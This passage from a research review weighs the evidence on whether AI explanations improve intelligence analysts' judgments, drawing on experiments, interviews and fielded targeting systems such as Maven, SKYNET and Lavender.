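| Effect of an explanation | Not significant | Larger gains over people alone |

The last row of the 2026 results compares different experiments, so the apparent benefit of explanations may reflect better models or easier tasks in the experiments that included them. The team describes the link as exploratory. Haag's comparison of explained and unexplained AI is closer to the choice an agency faces, and its results are less encouraging for explanations.

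In the 2024 analysis, whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more than explanations did. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (*g* = +0.46), but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they scored only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. An experienced imagery analyst checking launcher alarms may be in the same position as the people who identified the birds, but a newcomer checking a forecast of an attack probably is not.

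### Why people accept wrong outputs

One proposed reason for overreliance is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Military research had found something similar well before DARPA's programme. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of a US Army base, with help from an automated aid. Participants who saw the aid make mistakes came to distrust it, even when it was reliable. Those who learned why it might err trusted it and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted and although the explanation did not help them identify the next error.

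In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer* (Matschak, Ilja and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations directly reduced the cases in which consulting the AI did harm, but they also increased overreliance by making the AI seem more competent and leading people to place more of the responsibility on it. An agency that holds analysts answerable for AI-assisted judgments, as ICD 505 does, should be concerned about the shift in responsibility even if average accuracy stays the same.

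People may also decide that checking is not worth the trouble. Chen and colleagues describe work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weighed the effort of engaging with an explanation against simply deferring to the AI. In a simplified version, suppose a model is wrong with probability *e*, a check catches an error with probability *d*, an uncaught error costs *L* and a check costs *c*. Checking pays when

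*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

If a model is wrong 10% of the time and a check catches half of its errors, checking is worthwhile only when the harm from an error is more than 20 times the burden of a check. If the model is wrong only 2% of the time, the harm must be more than 100 times the burden. People therefore have less reason to check any one output from a better model. A useful explanation reduces the burden of a check (*c*) or increases the share of errors it catches (*d*). The explanations in the fraud study added between 6 and 16 seconds to each decision and did not noticeably help the analysts catch errors.

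That may be because most explanations do not help anyone verify an answer. Chen and colleagues distinguish between how a model decides and how the decision should be made. Feature weights show only the first, and the user has to supply the second. Participants who knew little about an occupation often saw nothing wrong with the weights and accepted the prediction. Some abandoned their own correct answer because the explanation seemed reasonable.

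Underreliance is also a danger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. A measure that makes people more sceptical of AI would not have helped these radiologists.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Several remedies, known as cognitive forcing functions, are meant to make people think before they accept an output. Some make people wait for the model's answer, and others have them decide for themselves before they see it. Chen and colleagues report that Buçinca and colleagues found these devices made people's reliance on explained AI more appropriate, but that people liked the system less because it took more effort. Analysts with a long queue would probably turn them off, so agencies would have to make analysts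 use them.

Another drawback of deciding first, Chen and colleagues warn, is that people who have just committed themselves to an answer may be less willing to follow the model. This reluctance helps when the model is wrong but does harm when the model is more accurate than the person, as it was with the fake hotel reviews. An agency should therefore compare the analyst and the model on the same cases before it imposes the rule. It could reserve the rule for judgments with serious consequences and let analysts see the detector's box at once when they are only sorting tiles.

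Another approach is to explain the model's general behaviour before work begins. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts could delegate individual prediction tasks to an AI, some of them after receiving an explanation of its overall logic. Those who received the explanation judged their own ability more accurately, and as a result they delegated more often and more effectively. The experts were deciding who should do a task, not checking an existing answer for errors. But the result suggests that an hour of training on the cases a detector handles poorly may be more useful than a heat map on every alarm.

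Agencies can also divide the work so that nobody has to second-guess a complete answer. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task, and their average gain over the better of the two working alone was not significant. The 2026 analysis linked such a division to better results, but again did not show that the division caused them. In the launcher case, the model could search the tiles and measure the vehicles while the analyst identified them.

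### From short tasks to analysts' work

Amarasinghe and colleagues argue that a convincing test needs the real task, real data, real users and a design that isolates the effect of the explanation. Most of these experiments lack at least one of the four. About 10,800 of the 12,700 participants in DARPA's studies worked without supervision, many of them through online labour markets. Participants in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment earned $4 for a session that typically took 18 minutes, so they had far less reason to study each explanation than an analyst whose mistake could lead to a strike.

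Explanations might be more useful to experts, who can recognise a bad reason. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did. Chen and colleagues also cite a study of child welfare offices in which inexperienced staff followed risk scores more closely, while senior staff tended to investigate further. But explanations did not measurably improve the decisions of the fraud analysts, who were also experts. Only experiments with intelligence staff can show directly which pattern holds for them.

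Some features of laboratory experiments may make explanations look better than they would in an agency. Chen and colleagues chose cases so that the model was wrong 37.5% of the time, which gave participants many errors to notice. When errors are rare, people get less practice at spotting them. Alufaisan and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right, so they could learn when to trust the model.

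Analysts also seldom choose between two fixed answers. They can wait for another satellite pass, ask a colleague or report that they do not know. The fraud study comes closest to these conditions because its analysts could pass on a doubtful order and faced fraudsters posing as ordinary customers. But the shop eventually learns of missed fraud from cardholders who never placed the orders charged to them, whereas an imagery analyst who wrongly dismisses a launcher as a crane may never discover the mistake.

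## Experiments and interviews with intelligence analysts and their customers

A few research teams have tested explanations on imagery analysts, editors and criminal intelligence analysts, and others have interviewed analysts and the officials who read their reports. Analysts generally say they want to understand AI tools, while officials mostly want to know that someone has checked them. In the experiments, however, people who understood a tool better did not make measurably better judgments with it.

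### Counting cars with an invented model

The most encouraging figures come from *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University. Stephen Hood, a researcher from the NGA, asked 75 imagery analysts to count the four-door sedans in four blurry satellite images, with help from what he told them was an AI agent. The "low explainability" group saw only the agent's count. The "high explainability" group saw counts from six models and a table of statistics for those models, and Hood told them to pick the model with the lowest scores on two measures of fit. Two other analysts had already agreed on the correct answers.

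Forty-seven of the 75 analysts finished. Those who saw the table were off by 3.94 cars on average, and those who saw only the agent's count were off by 6.06. If the display made no difference, a gap this large would appear about 3% of the time.

Hood treats the result as qualified support for explainable AI. But the table cannot have given analysts any insight into a model, because there was no model. Hood drew each recommendation at random from a range centred on the correct answer and invented the statistics. The sample display in the monograph even contains impossible values. One of its measures of fit is the Akaike information criterion:

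AIC = −2 log *L* + 2*k*

Here *L* measures how well a model fits the data, and *k* is the number of quantities estimated in fitting the model. Since *k* can't be negative, AIC can't be lower than −2 log *L*. Yet for the model that analysts were supposed to pick, the table listed an AIC of 3,122 and a −2 log *L* of 3,824.

The table did not measurably change how much analysts relied on the agent either. Their counts differed from the agent's recommendation by 5.0 on average with the table and 6.0 without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

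The gain in accuracy may have other causes. The six models in the sample display gave counts from 4 to 26 cars, which may have warned analysts that the agent's count was uncertain and led them to count more carefully. Dropouts may also have contributed, since 22 of the 38 analysts shown the table finished, compared with 25 of the 37 who were not shown it. If careless analysts were more likely to give up when they saw the table, those who remained would look more accurate. The experiment would have been much more informative with a third group that received accurate information about a real model. If that group had done no better than the one given invented statistics, the content of the explanation would not have mattered.

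The monograph also greatly overstates the size of the effect, at 3.35 standard deviations. Dividing the gap between the averages by their standard errors, instead of by the standard deviations, reproduces this figure. A standard error measures the uncertainty in an average and shrinks as the sample grows, so it is much smaller than the spread between individuals. Working back from the reported test statistic, *F*, gives a more believable estimate:

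*d* = √(*F* × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)) = √(5.37 × (1/25 + 1/22)) ≈ 0.7

That would still be a substantial benefit, but with only 47 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.3.

### Letting people choose the display

In the other experiment, Hood asked 124 current and former NGA business analysts and editors to count the spelling and grammar errors in four texts. Half could choose between the table and the single number, and Hood assigned a display to the rest.

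The main text of the monograph says that people missed the correct count by 3.30 on average with the table and 3.90 with the single number. These figures are probably misplaced, because the monograph gives the same averages, with the same standard errors, for how much people said they relied on the agent. Its appendix on accuracy gives different ones:

| | Single number | Table of statistics |
|---|---|---|
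| Hood assigned the display | 4.83 (14 people finished) | 3.04 (14 people finished) |
| Participants chose the display | 3.35 (38 people finished) | 3.46 (17 people finished) |

Hood concludes that having a choice may matter more than having an explanation, because people who chose did fairly well with either display. However, 55 of the 62 people with a choice finished, compared with 28 of the 62 without one, so the table leaves out more than half of the people without a choice. People with a choice also picked their own display, so differences between those who picked each one may reflect the people rather than the displays. Dropouts may also have distorted the remaining comparison, between the two groups of 14 without a choice.

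As in the car experiment, neither the table nor the choice measurably changed how closely people followed the agent. An agency therefore shouldn't cite either experiment as evidence that explaining a model makes analysts more accurate. Hood's broader recommendation that managers measure how well analysts and a model perform together is sounder, because a model's own error rates do not show how it will change its users' decisions.

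### Knowing what a search leaves out

*The Impact of System Transparency on Analytical Reasoning* (Hepenstal, Zhang and Wong, 2023) tested a more useful kind of explanation. The team's system, Pan, answers questions such as which vehicles a person owns by searching a network of people, phones and organisations. To design it, the team had interviewed four experienced analysts about past investigations and identified 658 specific questions the analysts had needed to answer.

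Ten analysts from the British police, the National Crime Agency, the armed forces and the prison service then used Pan to investigate an illegal gun sale. They had to work out who owned the phone used to send a text message offering to buy the gun. All ten saw the search results as a diagram of linked people and objects. Five could also read what each step of a search was meant to do and what its limits were. For example, a search for connections between two people returned only the shortest path, and only if it had three links or fewer.

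The researchers recorded what the analysts said, sorted the remarks by type and compared how often each type occurred in ten minutes:

| Difference expected with the descriptions | Probability of a gap this large by chance |
|---|---|
| More remarks showing understanding of Pan | 4.2% |
| Fewer remarks showing misunderstanding of Pan | 0.5% |
| Fewer delays of over three minutes between questions | 0.9% |
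| More remarks showing understanding of the case | 48.5% |
| Fewer remarks showing misunderstanding of the case | 36.4% |

Running five tests makes it more likely that at least one will produce a result by chance, so a common correction is to require a probability below 1% instead of 5%. The findings on misunderstanding of Pan and on delays meet this stricter standard, but the finding on understanding of Pan does not.

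The analysts' remarks show how the descriptions helped. One analyst assumed that two people had no connection because Pan had found no path between them, then read about the three-link limit and corrected the mistake. Another, who had no descriptions, believed that Pan returned every indirect link. According to Hepenstal and colleagues, this led the analyst to discount an important suspect.

Analysts who do not know the limits of a search can easily mistake a lack of results for a lack of connections. They can make the same mistake with the launcher detector by assuming that a tile without an alarm contains no launcher. Analysts could use a description of the terrain where the detector performs badly to learn where the absence of an alarm means little, which they can't learn from heat maps on the alarms it does raise.

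Hepenstal and colleagues go further and conclude that transparency improved the analysts' reasoning about the data. The evidence for this is weak. All ten analysts reached a plausible hypothesis that the data supported, and the scenario had no provable answer, so the researchers could not count right and wrong conclusions. The researchers had also built the system they were testing, and a single researcher operated it in every session.

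Pan is also easier to explain than a neural network. It follows set search rules, so its designers can say exactly where a search stops. The makers of a neural network that detects launchers would first have to test it to find its limits.

### A scorecard based on ICD 203

Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, turned the nine tradecraft standards in ICD 203 into MAST, a checklist for AI tools. MAST grades the software, whereas McMahon's proposed amendment would place a duty on analysts. Evaluators give a tool from 0 to 3 points on each standard. A tool that summarises reports would score well on separating information from judgment if it linked each summary to the reports behind it, but badly on analysis of alternatives if it offered a single summary of patchy or unreliable data.

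The score does not measure how often a tool is right. Blasch and colleagues describe even the accuracy standard mainly as stating likelihoods clearly and precisely. A tool could therefore earn points for saying plainly that an attack is 80% likely, whether or not such forecasts usually come true.

For *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023), Salehi, Ba and colleagues built two tools to test the scorecard. Each had a full version, designed to score well, and a bare version closer to a black box. Airport security officers used one tool to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Intelligence analysts from the Department of Homeland Security used the other to look for a terrorist plot in news reports about a fictional city, some of which contained false leads. Its full version let analysts open the original documents, explore a map of topics and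 read about the tool's data and methods. The analysts then wrote a 250-word report, which four researchers graded against the true answer.

| | Face matching, full | Face matching, bare | News search, full | News search, bare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 73 | 73 | 11 | 12 |
| Scorecard total, from 9 to 36 | 26.5 | 21.0 | 27.8 | 19.9 |
| General trust, from 1 to 7 | 4.62 | 4.18 | 5.11 | 4.42 |
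| Performance | 77% correct | 75% correct | Report score 2.82 | Report score 3.33 |

Participants gave both full versions significantly higher scorecard totals. General trust was significantly higher only for face matching, though the intelligence analysts rated the full news tool as more credible and less risky. Neither difference in performance was significant. With so few intelligence analysts, the report scores are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2.1 points to a gain of about 1.1. Analysts with the full version took about ten minutes longer on average (Cohen, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *PADTHAI-MM*).

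The face-matching algorithm was right on about 60% of the difficult pairs and over 95% of the easy ones. There were equal numbers of each, so it would have scored roughly 78% alone. The officers did no better than that with either version, even though in both versions they were asked to decide before they saw the algorithm's answer.

Salehi and colleagues also found that people who scored a tool higher on the checklist trusted it more. But they answered both sets of questions in one session, so anyone who liked the tool could have rated it highly on both. The researchers warn that some practitioners treat high trust as proof that a technology deserves it. In these tests, higher scores went with more trust but not with measurably better work, which should worry an agency that fears overreliance.

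Users' trust may also depend on features other than those that let analysts check a tool's output. Cohen and colleagues estimated how strongly each feature of the news tool was associated with users' trust. A page describing the system had the strongest association with trust in its purpose, while the tab of original documents was not prominent enough in the analysis to receive an estimate. These results are only suggestive because they come from 23 people's ratings, not from tests that removed features one at a time. An agency could still use the scorecard as a checklist when buying tools, for example to check that summaries link to their sources, as long as it measures error rates separately.

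### When analysts gain or lose trust

Interviews can reveal problems that a short experiment would miss. For *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*, Dorton and Harper (2022) asked people in American intelligence to describe an incident in which they gained or lost trust in an AI tool. The most common factors were explainability and performance, and most incidents involved at least two factors.

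In *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper describe early results from nine incidents in naval intelligence. They defined explainability broadly, as understanding what a tool does, why and how, and found that it was a factor in eight of the incidents, including all five in which someone lost trust.

In one of the incidents, a junior sailor on an aircraft carrier off Virginia reported an airborne threat. The officer responsible nearly called the crew to battle stations before realising that the threat could not be there. The sailor did not know that the software labelled each contact as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The sailor's section needed almost half the deployment to win back the officer's trust.

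A sentence about that setting during training would probably have prevented the false report, but a heat map of the radar signal probably would not have. Another participant, who collected signals intelligence, knew a tool's strengths and weaknesses, so used it to find signals worth checking but not to identify them. Both stories support giving analysts a global explanation of a tool's settings and weaknesses before they use it, but neither shows that analysts need a separate explanation for every output.

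The incidents can't show how often a lack of explanation causes trouble. Suppose nine in ten uses of AI in naval intelligence involve a tool that is hard to understand. Five uses picked at random would then all involve such a tool 59% of the time, because 0.9⁵ = 0.59. To find out whether poor explainability leads people to lose trust, researchers would also need to study ordinary uses in which nobody's trust changed.

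Other people's work affected trust too. Dorton (2022), in *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, found 27 such effects in the full set of 30 incidents. Ten concerned whether the tool's developers had involved users or other experts. Seven concerned the people who labelled or supplied data. One participant complained that labellers had to give a firm answer even when they did not know. Bad labels are a reason to distrust both a detector and any error rate an agency measures using them. Analysts could find such problems in a record of who labelled the data and whether the labellers could express doubt, but not in an explanation of a single alarm.

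In two incidents, people lost trust because colleagues had come to depend on a tool and could no longer recognise its mistakes. One participant said the human specialists no longer had to think critically about the work. An explanation does little to help people who no longer know enough to tell when it is wrong.

British analysts have raised similar practical concerns. According to UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, the Alan Turing Institute's 2022 report *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* found that technical explanations tend to focus on mathematics. The report recommended different explanations for analysts, data scientists and oversight bodies, which matches CREST's advice to tailor explanations to their recipients. It also recommended that analysts help test prototypes and that developers integrate models into the tools analysts already use.

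Increasing analysts' trust in a tool is not always the right goal. Dorton and Harper want analysts to be able to match their trust to the tool's real abilities, and Toniolo, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Human-machine collaboration in intelligence analysis*, also discuss supporting analysts without creating inappropriate trust. An explanation that makes analysts stop trusting a bad detector has worked, even though it would lower their scores on a trust questionnaire.

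### What customers ask for

Customers rarely see the model, and they ask for different things. Hughes and colleagues drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 British analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They also drew on an election security exercise they ran with senior officials, which used made-up outputs from a machine-learning classifier.

The decision-makers wanted a high level of assurance, meaning evidence that someone had checked the system's performance and security. They were more willing to trust AI-derived intelligence when interpretable non-AI sources confirmed it. They also trusted AI more to identify events than to determine their causes. Such an official might accept a model's finding that a launcher was present, but would want a human argument about why the brigade had moved.

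The preference for corroboration is sound if the sources are independent. In the launcher example, a radar check helped far more than a second image model with the same weakness. But a source that does not use AI is not necessarily independent. If an analyst looks at a tile because the detector drew a box on it, the box may influence what the analyst sees. A human source may have heard the story from someone who read the original AI-derived report. Customers would therefore need to know where each piece of evidence came from, as well as whether AI produced it.

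Hughes and colleagues recommend several forms of assurance. An accreditation programme would check a system's robustness, security and transparency and record its biases. Experts would give short, optional briefings before major decisions that depend on AI-derived intelligence. Finished reports would stay readable for people without technical training, and details of performance would be available on request.

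Optional briefings suit busy officials but rely on them to know when they need one. In the study, officials' technical knowledge varied greatly, and those who know least may be the least likely to ask. Hughes and colleagues expect that officials may eventually stop needing briefings as they grow more comfortable with AI-derived intelligence. However, an official can become comfortable because nobody has yet discovered the system's mistakes. A safer policy would stop briefings on a system only when its measured performance justifies it.

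Analysts and customers agree that they need to know a tool's limits, but they would use this information differently. An analyst who is warned that the tool often misses launchers in forests can decide which tiles to search by hand. A customer needs to know how that limit affects the judgment, for instance that the agency has found no launchers but would probably have missed any under trees. Hughes and colleagues make the analysts who write the assessment responsible for explaining this effect.

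### Stated wishes and measured effects

People who say they want explanations may not choose them. In Hood's text experiment, 38 of the 55 people who were given a choice and finished chose the single number over the table of statistics. This is consistent with the interviews, in which the naval participants wanted to know things such as a tool's default setting, not how well six models fitted the data. So if an agency responds to a demand for "explainability" by adding statistics to the screen, most of its analysts may turn them off.

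People also may not know how much they rely on a tool. In the car experiment, analysts who saw a single number said they relied on the agent slightly more than analysts who saw the table, although their counts were no closer to its recommendations. In the text experiment, two appendix tables contradict each other about which group reported more reliance. Memories of a past incident are probably no more accurate than these reports, especially once the person knows how the incident ended. Officials in an exercise may be more careful than usual because researchers are watching. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

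None of these interview studies measured whether giving people what they asked for improved their decisions. The customers sensibly wanted assurance and corroboration, but a proper test would give officials reports based on both correct and false detections and check whether assurance and corroboration helped them tell the two apart.

The experiments did measure performance in some form, but most were too small to detect a modest improvement. For a simple comparison between two groups, a common rule of thumb is

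people needed in each group ≈ 16 / *d*²

where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. A study of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Turning the formula around gives the smallest effect that each experiment was likely to find:

| Experiment | People in each group | Smallest effect it would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Pan | 5 | 1.8 |
| News search | 11 or 12 | 1.2 |
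| Counting errors in text, display assigned | 14 | 1.1 |
| Counting cars | 22 or 25 | 0.8 |
| Face matching | 73 | 0.5 |

With an effect of 1.8, the average person with the explanation would do better than about 96% of the people without it. The Pan study's failure to find a difference in understanding of the case is therefore weak evidence that no difference exists. Small studies can also exaggerate the effects they do find, because only an unusually large gap will be statistically significant.

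If explanations helped intelligence analysts as slightly as they did people in the pooled experiments, say by 0.2 standard deviations, a test with two separate groups would need about 800 analysts. An agency could manage with far fewer if every analyst worked with both displays on different cases:

total analysts ≈ 16(1 − *ρ*) / *d*²

Here *ρ* is the correlation between analysts' scores with the two displays. If analysts who do well with one display usually do well with the other (*ρ* = 0.8), about 80 analysts would be enough. The agency would have to mix the displays in random order so that practice did not favour whichever came last. It should also record each analyst's answer before and after they see the model's output, which would measure reliance much better than asking them about it afterwards.

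## Observations of detection systems in use

Analysts who use detection systems in real operations face deadlines, outdated databases and commanders who want targets. The experiments did not reproduce these conditions. Enough is publicly known about five systems to compare them, although most of the information comes from leaks, anonymous officials and journalists.

| System | What the user gets | Reported performance | Human check |
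|---|---|---|---|
| Maven's video detector (US military) | A box and a label on the video | 60% to 80% accurate | An analyst corrects the boxes |
| Experimental missile detector (US Air Force, 2021) | A detection with a confidence level | Right about 25% of the time, at 90% confidence | None described, because this was a test |
| SKYNET (US National Security Agency) | A score for each phone user | Missed half of the couriers it sought and wrongly flagged 0.18% of other people | Unclear from the leaked slides |
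| Lavender (Israeli army) | A score from 1 to 100 for each person | Wrong about 10% of the time | About 20 seconds according to officers, an independent examination according to the army |
| Maven Smart System (US military, Iran, 2026) | Suggested targets, with coordinates and priorities | No public figure | Reviewers, lawyers and a commander |

### Maven's boxes

Project Maven's first detector reached the Middle East in December 2017 and searched video from small reconnaissance drones. A week into combat trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. A press report reposted on the blog Deep Blue Horizon (2017) describes how the software drew a box around an object, classified it and tracked it, while a second program put it on a map. The analyst corrected the software's mistakes, which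 helped it learn. An encyclopedia article, *Project Maven*, describes a later version with yellow boxes around potential targets and blue boxes around friendly forces or no-strike zones.

An analyst who disagrees with a detector's bounding box can look at the video, even though the box does not explain why the detector responded. Analysts' corrections also provide a running count of false alarms. They are much less informative about misses, because an overlooked vehicle has no box to correct.

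In later tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training data. These tests do not show that Maven had deteriorated since 2017, because the objects and conditions may have differed. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that troops in a 2020 exercise used satellite imagery and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank. This counted as a success in the exercise, but an enemy could use an inflatable tank as a decoy to produce the same detection.

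The best-documented harm from a Maven detection occurred even though the detection was correct. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said all three were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

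Maven correctly detected a vehicle. A faithful heat map would have highlighted it and might have made the commander more confident. But the commander needed to know who was inside and what they intended, which the detector could not determine. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, so the account rests largely on Manson's sources.

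Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found that civilian harm increased. Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. This weakens the claim that AI made strikes more precise, but does not show that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used Maven, and the Trump administration had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017.

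### The Air Force's overconfident detector

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* first reported the 2021 trial. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, said the experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. He said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90%.

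At that accuracy, about 75 of every 100 detections would be wrong, whereas the stated confidence implies 10. This figure is rough because Simpson did not say how many images were used or separate misses from false alarms. Some later accounts make the result sound worse. Military Times, for example, wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but the original report describes a test.

Simpson attributed the fault to unsuitable training data. A heat map for each detection might have helped a tester find the cause, but comparing the viewing angles in the training images with those from the new sensor would have been simpler. Testing the program on the new sensor revealed the fault, which supports the case for validation, as long as agencies repeat it whenever a sensor changes. Recalibrating the scores on images from the new sensor could have lowered the stated confidence to about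 25%. This would not have made the detector more accurate, but an analyst could have used its output as a weak cue.

### SKYNET and the journalist

In 2015 The Intercept published National Security Agency (NSA) slides, leaked by Edward Snowden, about a programme called SKYNET. The programme used phone records to look for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. Its model scored people on patterns such as their journeys, contacts and how often they swapped SIM cards. The highest-scoring traveller between Peshawar and Lahore was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job included meeting militants. The slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied.

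The NSA trained the model on six of seven known couriers and tested whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 other people. Seven couriers are far too few to measure a miss rate reliably, but at a setting that missed half the couriers, the model wrongly flagged 0.18% of everyone else. Among the 55 million people whose records the slides mention, that would be 99,000 false alarms. If 1,000 of the 55 million were couriers, about one in 200 people flagged would be a courier. Adding other suspects to the training data cut the false-alarm rate to 0.008%, which would raise the share to about one in ten.

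An explanation could have helped here. If an analyst had learned that Zaidan's score came from his travel and his contacts with militants, the obvious next question would have been who else travels and talks like that. But one of the slides already recorded that he worked for Al Jazeera, and the NSA still presented him as an example of what the model could do. An explanation would have helped only an analyst willing to consider innocent reasons for his travel and contacts.

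The slides are good evidence of how the NSA tested an early version. They do not establish what analysts saw on their screens, how long they spent on each name, or whether anyone was attacked because of a score.

### Lavender and the army's denial

In April 2024, the magazine +972 published six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers' account of a system called Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people during the first weeks of the war. A check of several hundred names had found that it was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake.

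Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, a check that would catch only one kind of mistake. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The officers said no rule required them to find out why the system had chosen someone or to examine the intelligence behind the choice. One said the training data had counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives.

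The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The army and the six officers agree that the system existed but disagree about what it did and how officers used it. Six officers describing the same practice are stronger evidence than one, but outsiders have seen neither the software nor a sample of the reviews.

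If the officers are right, an explanation might have exposed some of the errors, for example by showing that a man's score depended on calls to a civil defence station. But nobody can weigh that in 20 seconds along with everything else, and the rules did not require anyone to consider it. The loose labels would have been easier to find in a record of the training data than in an explanation.

### The school in Minab

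On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 deaths. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), 123 of the victims the group identified were children. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although a preliminary military inquiry reportedly found its forces at fault.

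Many people immediately suspected AI. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform that combines imagery, intelligence and other data. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (Washington Post, 2026) reported that Maven had suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former officials who thought the site had probably come from a list that people had compiled over decades. Officials also told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. None of these accounts establishes whether Maven suggested or ranked the school as a target.

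The evidence for old data is much stronger. The school had once been part of a naval base, but satellite images show a wall between the two from 2015 and a separate entrance to the school by early 2016. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst flagged the change in 2019, using a tool that had no link to the official target database. Other staff later reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input.

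Haste made the old data more dangerous. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders, for "expediency", bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely outdated. American forces hit 5,500 targets in the first 12 days, or about 460 a day, according to the Washington Post. Checking them properly would have taken a lot of work but was possible. If comparing old and new images took an hour for each of 1,000 first-day targets, 125 analysts could have done it in one eight-hour shift.

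A faithful explanation of a Maven suggestion would probably have pointed to the database entry that called the building a military site, which would have made the suggestion look better founded than it was. The entry's age was more useful, and if Cohen's sources are right, commanders knew it and went ahead anyway. A traceable link between the two systems could, however, have put the 2019 note in front of a reviewer.

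Analysts also need a way to raise disagreements. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) asked what formal procedures let analysts report concerns about a target, and what review follows. The analyst in this case was right for seven years, but this had no effect.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that the military and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still can't correct the official databases. Albergotti argues that AI probably wouldn't have made the original mistake, because an internet search could have found the school.

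That is plausible for this school, but the value of such a tool also depends on how many false alarms it raises. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 listed sites have become civilian, and that the software flags 4 of them along with 20% of the other 995. Reviewers would get 203 alerts, of which 199 would be wrong. Commanders who bypassed the earlier warnings might bypass these too, unless a rule blocked the strike until someone resolved the alert.

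The accounts of the inquiry come mainly from anonymous officials, whose own agencies may share the blame. The accounts agree on the outdated entry, and satellite images support them. The claim about ignored warnings comes from fewer people. The military had not published its findings by late September, and Cohen's sources said it had not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review by early July. A US official replied that the separate investigation was supposed to replace that review.

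### Language models in analysis

Language models now do part of the reading in such systems. According to Albergotti, Anthropic's Claude scanned and summarised documents for Maven. Collins (2026) reports in *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* that the CIA's tool, Osiris, summarises open-source material and that all 18 US intelligence agencies use it. Wide use shows that staff have access to a tool, but not how often its summaries omit important information. A summary of the Minab file could have quoted the database accurately and still misled its reader by omitting the date.

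Manson told NPR (2026) that someone had assured her the military could control AI's capacity for error fairly well, and she said this claim needed continual testing. An agency could test AI summaries by planting a decisive detail in some files, such as a note that a building had become a school, and counting how many summaries of those files mention it.

### What agencies use in place of explanations

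One substitute is accreditation, in which an agency tests a model and approves it for a stated use. The NGA announced a pilot programme for accrediting imagery models in 2024, and Hughes and colleagues recommended something similar for Britain. In the Air Force trial, a certificate for "missile detection" would have badly misled users. The approval would have needed to specify single missiles seen at an oblique angle by a named sensor, so that users knew it did not cover the overhead images. Accreditation also covers only the model, so accrediting Maven, however thoroughly, would not have updated the entry for the school.

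Users who can see test reports get more specific information. The public figures for Maven, 80% and 60%, are of little use to an analyst who doesn't know the terrain, the type of object and the false-alarm rate. Training can supply some of this information, but the accounts of these five systems include no measurements of whether trained users catch more errors.

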